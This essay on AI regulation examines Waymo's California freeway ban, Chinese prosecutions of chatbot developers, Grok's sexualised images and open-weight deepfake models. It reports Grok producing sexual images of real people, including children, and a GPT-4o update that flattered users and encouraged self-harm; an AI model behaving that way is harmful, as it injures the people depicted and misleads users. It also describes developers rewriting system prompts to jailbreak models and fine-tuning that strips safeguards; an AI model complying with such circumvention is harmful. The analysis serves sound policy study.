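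Once the cars are on the road, the company must report crashes to the state and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new standards for the staff who assist cars remotely, and temporary emergency exclusion zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit, and Cruise lost its permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

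### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it issued a software recall for 3,871 cars, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports. In its filing with the federal regulator, Waymo said its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway rides in late July, after software updates.

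The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

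On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Its service continued on city streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

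The DMV could prohibit Waymo's cars from using freeways without a human driver and leave the rest of the service alone. It did not have to decide whether Waymo's software was safe in general.

The software still mattered. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where its cars might well have made the same mistakes. The June recall had applied to cars with the fifth-generation driving system, wherever they were. In that respect, a recall is more like a rule for models than a permit is.

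It also matters that three cars entered the same closure. McDermid and colleagues describe common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. A fleet with a low average crash rate could therefore still have many cars fail at once.

### What the crash figures cover

Waymo had a strong safety record when the DMV imposed the ban. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It finds about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

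| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on similar roads. Waymo adjusts this benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because the federal government estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

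The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's rate varies fairly little between them, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the difference between a 71% and a 90% reduction therefore comes from the human rate.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar overall result. The institute reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was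 small.

The study relied on mileage that Waymo had volunteered, so it was not fully independent of the company. Other companies do not volunteer theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's announcement, adds that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

The 82% figure does not show that the freeway ban was a mistake, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and a crash count leaves out cars that drive into work zones without hitting anything. The figure also describes a whole service, so it can't show how much of the result comes from the driving software and how much from the sensors, choice of routes or remote staff. Another company could not assume the same results if it put the software into a different car.

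### What a general-purpose model lacks

McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of an application in its setting "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is the work developers do on a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on a use for it, such as retraining it, adding filters and testing whether it can help with bioweapons. Upstream work lacks several things that made California's approach possible.

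A robotaxi has a bounded task. Safety engineers sometimes try to analyse a component without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or use one to drive only the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. An LLM has far more possible uses than a motor. Khlaaf concluded that evaluating general-purpose models for risk was intractable because nobody had defined the conditions in which they should operate, and proposed writing ODDs for them too.

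Defining a domain of use is easier for a product than for the model inside it. The furniture retailer could state that its chatbot answers questions about its own products and pays refunds up to a fixed amount, then test it within those limits. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems also start from a system's stated purpose. But while a passenger can't persuade a robotaxi to drive across a field, users can try to persuade a chatbot to go outside its domain, and those who want help making a nerve agent will try.

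It also helped that Waymo develops the driving software, runs the fleet and holds the permits. The DMV therefore knew whom to order off the freeways, and Waymo could comply. Control of the furniture chatbot is split among the LLM's developer, the retailer and perhaps a separate host. If the LLM's weights are open, there may be no company that can stop people from using it.

Crashes are also fairly easy to count. Phishing emails written by an LLM are harder to count because they look much like any others and their senders don't report them. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while tests of AI models have found that tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since one describes normal operation and the other a deliberate attack. They add that whether the jailbreak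 rate is acceptable depends on the use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

Finally, California could reverse its permission before anyone was hurt. A developer can likewise withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Withdrawal also works best when small failures come before large ones, as they did on Route 101, but the first failure involving a pathogen might be catastrophic.

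Safety engineers use the term "particular risk" for failures whose effects spread widely. For example, when an aircraft engine breaks apart, the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the theft of a model's weights and the dangerous capabilities that developers test for are also particular risks. They admit that engineers still need systematic methods for working out the possible consequences of such events.

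For more ordinary failures, they want upstream tests to inform downstream ones. Developers know, for example, that models can do badly on inputs unlike their training data. If a driving model trained in France is to be used in Germany, engineers have to ask specifically whether the road signs mean the same thing and whether they are large enough for the car to recognise from the same distance. Only someone who knows German roads can work out how the model's weakness would affect the car there.

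Responsibility is divided among regulators in the same way. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for AI that plans ships' voyages, much as California's DMV is for driverless cars. McDermid and colleagues say that such agencies lack both the legal powers and the capacity to oversee general-purpose models themselves. If a hospital's software used the same LLM as the ships, a flaw in the LLM could affect both, but each regulator would examine only the product it oversees.

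## The AlienChat prosecution in Shanghai

California could take Waymo off the freeways without deciding whether the driving software or the company's use of it was at fault, since Waymo controlled both. Criminal courts in Shanghai had a harder case, in which two developers had built a companion chatbot, AlienChat, on foreign LLMs they had not trained. The chatbot wrote sexual text for paying users. The trial court convicted the developers of making obscene material, although a model had written the replies and users had taken part in every conversation.

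### The app and the police sample

The developers started work on AlienChat in May 2023 and released it the next month, offering young people intimacy and emotional support. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they connected it to the foreign models illegally, without a security assessment or registration. They promoted it with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. In April 2024, after a user complained, the police arrested both developers and the service shut down.

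By then AlienChat had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of them paying. The paying users had spent more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) on membership fees, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 of them, or 29%, obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users.

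Sexual chats were therefore not confined to a few customers. But the sample left out the four-fifths of users who did not pay. It also measured the output of the whole app, so it could not show how much the model, the developers' system prompt, the characters and the users' own messages each contributed.

### What the trial court found

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. It found that they had written and revised the system prompt to get past the model's ethical limits, and it treated the prompt's wording as evidence of intent. AlienChat reviewed only the characters' background stories, and nobody substantively checked users' messages or the chatbot's replies. The court concluded that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the content.

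The court described writing the system prompt as training the AI to produce obscene text. On the reported facts, the developers did no training, because the prompt was part of the deployment system and did not change the model's weights. This helps the prosecution in one way, since the prompt was part of what set AlienChat apart from other products built on the same model. It also helps the defence, since a prompt can only draw out text the model can already write.

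The court also relied on China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and give a service provider a producer's responsibility for generated content. AlienChat operated under these rules for about eight months. Regulators can use them to identify which company to pursue when an app produces illegal text. But the rules don't establish whether that company "made" the text under criminal law, since a company can be responsible for content it did not create.

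### The case for blaming the model or the users

Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, argued that the client had edited the prompt to make the chatbot more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. According to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Zhou also said that foreign models at the time were prone to sexual replies, and that technical experts supported this. In Zhou's view, a start-up that had not developed the base model should have received a warning or advice on fixing its product.

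The argument about the model is relevant to the developers' intent, but it is a weaker defence than it first seems. If the models they chose tended to write sexual text, they had more reason to check the output. Wherever the tendency came from, they could have added a filter, rewritten the prompt or switched to another model. They might have had an excuse if they did not know about the tendency, but their ignorance is hard to believe when 94% of the app's sampled paying users had such chats.

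Zhou said that the users had directed the conversations, which nobody else saw, and questioned whether the chats had harmed them. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate the text. Since nobody had charged the users, Yan questioned punishing the developers for helping them. A Chinese analyst who asked not to be named disagreed, saying that an AI designed to produce explicit content endangers society even if the chats are private.

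Zhou asked the appeal court to hear from AI experts and to allow experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic text. "Necessarily" is too strict a test, because LLM output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce different replies. A better experiment would send the same user messages to the same model with the developers' prompt and with a neutral one, and compare how often obscene text appeared. But that might have been impossible by 2026, because companies update and withdraw the models they host.

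A perfect experiment would still not divide the blame. Suppose it produced these (invented) results:

| Arrangement | Obscene chats | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' prompt, permissive model, users who push for sexual content | 40% | |
| Same, but with a neutral prompt | 5% | 35 points |
| Same, but with users who do not push | 3% | 37 points |
| Same, but with a stricter model | 2% | 38 points |

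The three reductions add up to 110 percentage points, when there are only 40 to explain, because most of the obscene chats needed all three ingredients. The developers, the users and the model's maker could therefore each say truthfully that most of the chats would not have happened without the others. To apportion blame, a court has to look at what each party knew, intended and had a duty to do. The overlap makes prevention easier, because changing any one of the three ingredients would prevent nearly all of these chats.

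### What changed on appeal

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court first heard the appeal on 14 January 2026. According to the defence, the judges said that the case involved complex technical principles and that they had to consider whether an authoritative expert should explain them. They adjourned and held a second hearing on 21 May. On 3 December they upheld both sentences but changed the offence from "making" obscene material for profit to "making and disseminating" it.

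Officials had disagreed from the start about whether the offence was making or disseminating obscene material. 刘 (2026) follows the charges against one of the developers in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for the Beijing News. The police detained this developer on suspicion of making obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for making and disseminating it, and for illegally using an information network, but eventually indicted the developer for dissemination alone. The trial court accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination and convicted both developers of making obscene material instead.

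The first news of the appeal ruling came from a defendant's family and a defence lawyer. 刘 and 扬子晚报 report the offence and the sentences, but nothing the judges said about the model, the prompt or any expert evidence. It is therefore unclear how the court resolved the technical dispute, or whether it needed to.

Because the new name adds dissemination, the conviction may depend less on what caused the output. A company that delivers obscene text to subscribers arguably disseminates it whether the text comes from the model's own tendencies or from the system prompt, much as a bookshop distributes books it did not write. But the judges also kept "making" in the name, so they must have attributed at least some of the production to the developers.

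The unchanged sentences are weak evidence of what the judges thought. China's Criminal Law covers making obscene material for profit and disseminating it for profit in the same article, with the same range of penalties. An appeal court also generally may not lengthen a sentence when only the defendants have appealed.

### Substantive control in the Yuyao case

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons in a similar case. 新浪财经's *篡改AI模型生成淫秽图片、色聊收费！靠淫秽内容牟利，6人获刑* (2026) reported the verdict on 13 September 2026. In July 2024, three months after the AlienChat arrests, a programmer at a large game company came across a foreign erotic chatbot and decided to build a similar one. The programmer and five others rewrote system prompts to jailbreak a base model, set up characters for users to choose from, and added a paid image generator. The service opened in January 2025 and produced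 more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Police arrested the whole team in September 2025. Examiners checked 12,500 of the still images and judged more than 9,000 of them obscene.

The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. Legal Daily (法治日报)'s *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the court agreed, but held that users had acted inside a technical framework the defendants had built in advance. The court therefore found that the defendants had "substantive control" over the output and that their conduct was a direct cause of it in criminal law. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that generative models usually have built-in safety filters and are not in themselves tools of crime, but that the defendants had turned a general tool into a specialised one. All six received prison terms of between three years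 and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed.

This is a reasonable reply to Yan's objection about tools. The seller of a general-purpose tool leaves the buyer to decide how to use it, but the Yuyao team had made most of that decision before it had any customers.

However, control alone does not single out one party. The base model's developer could have made the model's refusals harder to get around. Users also have some control, and China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a ruling against users in another case. The furniture retailer controls its chatbot as fully as the Yuyao team controlled theirs, yet few people would call the retailer the maker of an obscene story that one customer coaxed the chatbot into writing.

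The Yuyao court also relied on the fact that the defendants had repeatedly probed the model's safety limits and broken through them. This reasoning applies only if the model has limits to break. Suppose another team downloads an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has already removed, writes a bland system prompt and charges for access. This team has as much control over its service as the defendants had over theirs, but it hasn't circumvented any safety limits. If a court insisted on circumvention, developers could protect themselves by choosing the most permissive model available. A test based on what a company knowingly allows would avoid this problem. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes a study that found tech companies can be prosecuted under German law if they tolerate abuse.

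A third case, from Wucheng district in the nearby city of Jinhua, involved people who used AI tools but ran no AI service. 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) reports that seven people generated obscene pictures of cartoon characters and sold more than 130,000 of them, mostly through fan groups. One of the seven, a former restaurant worker, let fans vote on the next character, then generated, selected and adjusted the pictures.

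| | AlienChat | Yuyao | Wucheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Companion app | Chatbot with image generator | Packs of pictures |
| Who asked the AI for the content | Users | Users | The defendants |
| Income | Over 3.63 million yuan | Over 170,000 yuan | Over 160,000 yuan |
| Offence | Making and disseminating | Making | Making, copying, selling and disseminating |
| Prison terms | Four years; 18 months | About three to four years | Eight months to two years, all suspended |

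The Wucheng sellers had the closest control over each picture and received the lightest sentences. But they also had no criminal records, gave up their profits and admitted guilt, so their sentences do not show that the courts consider building a service worse than making the pictures oneself. Zhu also warned against relying too much on quantity, since AI can produce images in bulk at one click. Zhu wanted courts to distinguish mass production from production on request, and public distribution from closed exchanges. Both distinctions favour AlienChat, because its chats were closed and the chatbot wrote them in response to individual users.

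### Remedies that change one layer

A prison sentence does not require anyone to redesign a product, but privacy cases more often end with an order or settlement that does. Someone then has to choose which part of the product to change.

Italy's order against ChatGPT, at the end of March 2023, followed a leak that let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The data protection authority's objections covered training data and OpenAI's failure to check users' ages. About four weeks later, the service returned with an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training.

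These changes addressed some of the complaints better than others. Age checks belong in the product, because the model cannot check a customer's date of birth. An objection form can keep a person's data out of future training, but the existing model did not change, and OpenAI kept offering it in other countries throughout.

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from the internet. Its algorithm turns each face into a set of numbers and compares a new photograph with those in the database. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, and they settled in 2022. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed to keep the database from Illinois government agencies, including the police, for five years. Police elsewhere could still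 use it, and Clearview could still sell the algorithm without the database.

It made sense for the Clearview settlement to leave the algorithm alone, because identifying a stranger from a photograph also requires a large collection of named faces. Without that collection, the same algorithm can still check whether a traveller matches a passport photo, which threatens privacy much less. But the settlement binds only Clearview, and another company with a good algorithm could build its own database. In Italy, part of the complaint was about how OpenAI had made the model, so no change to the service could fully answer it.

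### Blame and prevention

Criminal investigations can reveal much about how a product fails, because police and prosecutors can obtain chat logs, system prompts and payment records that outside researchers rarely see. In AlienChat's case, these showed that the review process checked character profiles, while the obscene text appeared in the conversations, which suggests that the conversations should be checked too. Other Chinese developers seem to have drawn the same lesson. The South China Morning Post notes that after the arrests, some of them expanded their lists of blocked words, improved their filters and invited users to test them.

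But a criminal trial judges only the defendants. The makers of the foreign models might have been able to reduce sexual output in many apps at once, whether or not they were to blame for AlienChat. The arrests left the models available to others and did not stop the Yuyao team, who may never have heard of the case. Courts also do not usually see apps that combine a similar model and prompt with a good filter and cause no trouble, although anyone designing a safeguard would want to study them.

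Determining fault is also slow. AlienChat ran for about ten months before the arrests, and the final ruling came 32 months after them. That delay may be tolerable when the harm builds up one chat at a time and the authorities can end it by closing the app. Such a slow process would be of little use against someone who had used an LLM to help make a pathogen.

Rules that apply before launch can be enforced without first finding someone to blame for a harm. China already had such rules, and AlienChat's developers ignored them when they skipped the security assessment. In April 2026, five government departments issued further measures for AI services that imitate human companions, and these took effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes these measures as the first to treat the emotional pull of human-like AI as the central risk.

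In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the measures leave it unclear whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and risk assessments in advance. If "indirect" includes the company that supplies the model, the supplier and the app's developers would each have duties to meet before launch, and nobody would first have to prove which of them caused the output. China would still find it hard to enforce such duties against a foreign supplier, like those whose models AlienChat used.

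## Sexual deepfakes from a hosted product and from open-weight models

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began undressing people in photographs. Unlike AlienChat's developers, xAI could not point to a model that somebody else had trained. The company had developed Grok, ran it as a service and had built it into Musk's social network, X, so xAI could change almost any part of the product.

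People also make sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, with open-weight models on their own computers. The harm to the person in the picture is much the same as with a hosted product, but no company runs the service, so nobody can switch off a feature or suspend a user.

### Three million images

An X user could mention Grok under someone's photo and ask it, in a few words, to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result on X. Some of the people in the photos were children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) adds that some images showed children suffering physical harm.

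Grok posted these images publicly, so outsiders could count them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, analysed about 20,000 images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's count over a single day. The New York Times (2026) made its own estimate and reported another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

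| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of the sample | |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million of 4.6 million | 11,400 |

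The estimates differ partly because The New York Times counted only women and tried to be conservative, while CCDH included men and children.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling the 101 up to the full set of images gives about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and mistakes by the AI would widen that range. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

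None of these counts measures consent, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed to it. Some users presumably asked for images of themselves or of invented characters, but even if those made up half of CCDH's three million, 1.5 million would remain.

### What regulators demanded and what X changed

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review Grok's technology and governance. Indonesia blocked access to Grok, and French officials extended an existing investigation of X to deepfakes.

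X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the standalone Grok app reportedly still let users digitally undress real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The restriction therefore covered only one way of reaching Grok. Researchers cannot easily tell how much abuse stopped and how much moved to the app, because the app does not post its images where they can count them.

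X also had problems that changing Grok could not solve. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem of non-consensual AI images on the network extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) should already have made X look for this risk, because it requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. In early December 2026, almost a year after the scandal, the European Commission had still not reached a decision in its investigation.

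This case counts against the view that assessing whole systems is enough. X and xAI had the logs, the users' accounts and the power to restrict the feature, and a tester with one photograph could have found the problem before launch. But the value of a risk assessment depends on what the company chooses to assess. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

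xAI had also chosen to allow sexual content. A study of video generators published shortly before the scandal, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describes its Grok Imagine as fairly unusual among leading closed models because xAI deliberately let it produce sexual videos. OpenAI had made a different choice in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an early photorealistic image generator. It removed sexual images from the training data, blocked prompts that named celebrities and filtered the output. Researchers got past some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

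### Tracing abuse to a few open models

Kamachee and colleagues mainly studied open-weight models. They picked ten families of video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They then searched for each family's name in three Reddit forums about sexual AI content and three about ordinary AI art.

Two model families accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual forums. Stable Video Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, had 46%, compared with 24% in the ordinary forums. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40%, compared with 16%. On CivitAI, the most popular site for sharing sexual variants of models, Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos. But it also accounted for 91% of other videos there, so nearly everyone on the site used Wan, whether or not their videos were sexual.

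These searches count how often people mention or tag a model, which is only loosely related to how many images they make with it. Kamachee and colleagues also had to assume that people use the same models for non-consensual images as for sexual content in general. That is plausible, since both require the same abilities, but people on a forum for drawings of imaginary people may prefer different models from people in a group that targets classmates.

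The concentration is still useful to know about because many people run undressing apps, far more use them, and most of those people are hard to find. If most of the apps depend on a handful of models, a few developers can affect all of those apps through what they do before releasing the models.

### An accidental experiment

The best evidence on what training data can do comes from two Stability AI models, one trained with little data filtering and the other with much more. Stable Diffusion 1.0, released in August 2022, was trained on images from a huge collection scraped from the internet, which included pornography and some child abuse material. Within months, volunteers had built tools to adapt the model to a particular person from a few photos, so abusers were no longer limited to celebrities with thousands of pictures online.

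In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after using an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues later compared the two generations on CivitAI. The bottom two rows here follow from their figures:

| | 1.x, little filtering | 2.x, adult images removed | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | 1,401 |
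| Sexual variants of the model | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other variants of the model | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 81 |
| Sexual variants per 100 others | 49 | 20 | About 2.4 |

After adjusting for popularity, sexual variants were a little less than half as common among models built on 2.x, which is a worthwhile reduction. The first two rows make filtering look far more effective than that because people hardly used the second generation for anything, as the third row shows.

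On the other hand, the filter may be one reason for version 2.0's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content. They could do so because they still had copies of version 1. Adding the filter was the better decision, but Stability AI made it three months after releasing version 1, which it could no longer take back.

A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

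After releasing open weights, a developer can still publish a safer version, ask websites to remove harmful variants and threaten to enforce its licence. But all of these measures depend on other people cooperating, and the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to cooperate. The developer can be sure that a change will reach every copy only if it makes the change before release.

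### How long safeguards last

Some safeguards survive release better than others. Training a finished model to suppress sexual images puts the safeguard into the weights, unlike a separate filter. But most current methods are brittle, and further training can partly reverse them. Kamachee and colleagues cite one newer method that held up through 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. Casper and colleagues think enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

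Filtering out material before training seems to have the most lasting effect, at least for some subjects. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* still had much less dangerous knowledge than unfiltered ones after training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked less well against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, than against knowledge of whole scientific fields.

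It is unclear which of these cases intimate images resemble more. Teaching nudity to a model trained without it takes some skill and computing power, but anybody can find suitable pictures, whereas good material on making pathogens is scarce. I therefore expect the protection to be weaker for nudity than for virology. Wan 2.1 is another reason for caution, because it became a favourite for making sexual content even though Alibaba said it had filtered all of the model's training data for such content. Alibaba gave no details and did not answer the researchers' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too weak or users had restored the missing ability.

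A developer could find out by training its model further, as an abuser would, and then testing it. None of the ten developers in the video study reported doing this, and most said very little about intimate images.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered the training data for its open FLUX.2 image models and then trained the models against specific kinds of abuse. The company hired the firm Cinder to attack them with nearly 4,000 prompts. The training against abuse cut successful attacks by between 77% and 98%, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

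The company admits that this evaluation could not directly measure resistance to later modification, including by adapters. That is a large gap, because adapters and other altered versions are a major source of the abuse. The results are good evidence of what a casual user can do with the original download, but much weaker evidence of what a determined user can do with an altered copy.

### Checking an altered model without using it

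Websites that host models do receive the altered versions, but in large numbers. CivitAI reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters in 2024. A moderator can read an adapter's name and description, but an uploader who expects moderation will choose a bland name.

Testers often cannot run an adapter to check whether it produces child abuse material, because making the image could be a crime and somebody would have to look at it. In 2026, Suriyakumar, Wilson and Ghassemi sought a way to inspect altered models without generating images.

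This kind of inspection suits open weights particularly well because the website hosting an adapter has its weights and can examine them directly. The inspection measures a danger in the model, but it lets the host reduce that danger long after the original developer has lost control. It doesn't help with files that people share privately. A host would also have to decide what to do about an adapter that can make both lawful sexual images of consenting adults and unlawful ones of anyone else.

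### The case for keeping weights open

Advocates of openness say this is why safeguards should be spread across the whole system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting organised by Columbia University and Mozilla, argues that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models. Open weights let outsiders examine a model, and open filters let a small company protect its own product without depending on a large supplier. In the proceedings' analogy, a system built to do harm is a weapon, and a general-purpose one is a hammer that somebody may misuse.

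That distinction works fairly well here. An adapter trained to undress people in photos is a weapon in this sense, and a website can remove it without banning the underlying image model. But open filters help only people who want to use them, such as a company building on an open image model. Someone trying to make a fake nude of a colleague will not install one.

The marginal-risk argument is harder for this side to make about intimate images than about phishing, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves found that open models had substantially increased the danger of such images. The argument is stronger against restricting the next model, since another model of similar quality may add little for abusers who already have Wan. Black Forest Labs reasoned similarly when it compared its models with rivals' before deciding to release them.

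Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They point to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated files from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the files. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, and a teenager who would use an easy app may not bother to train a model. The comparison with piracy is reasonable for casual abuse, but it applies less well to a technically skilled person who is willing to spend a weekend making deepfakes of a former partner.

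Kamachee and colleagues do not want to prohibit powerful open models either. They think developers and hosting sites could prevent much of the harm without a ban, so their position is closer to that of open-model supporters than their criticism of particular companies might suggest.

Payment firms can help push a website to ban harmful models, but users can move the files to another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, CivitAI banned models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to those who make non-consensual AI pornography. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, although its rules also prohibited them. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

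Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want to give app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Their headline figure, one in six women members, uses a broad definition that includes search results for pages that may never have held an image. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to links to undressing tools, and this finding may matter more for prevention.

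### Laws on the act, the tool and the model

In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers both people who publish intimate images without consent and the websites that carry them. American and British rules now require websites to remove such images within 48 hours, while Shultz and colleagues found no fixed deadline in the EU. In September 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

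These laws apply equally whether the image came from Grok or from a model on somebody's laptop, which is a considerable advantage. But they mostly apply after someone has made the image, and a copy may survive elsewhere.

Arkansas's Act 827, passed in April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that somebody used to make a deepfake, if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". A court would have to decide whether a downloadable filter that any user can delete is reasonable. If it is, the law requires little of open-weight developers; otherwise, they would have to filter the training data or train safeguards into the weights.

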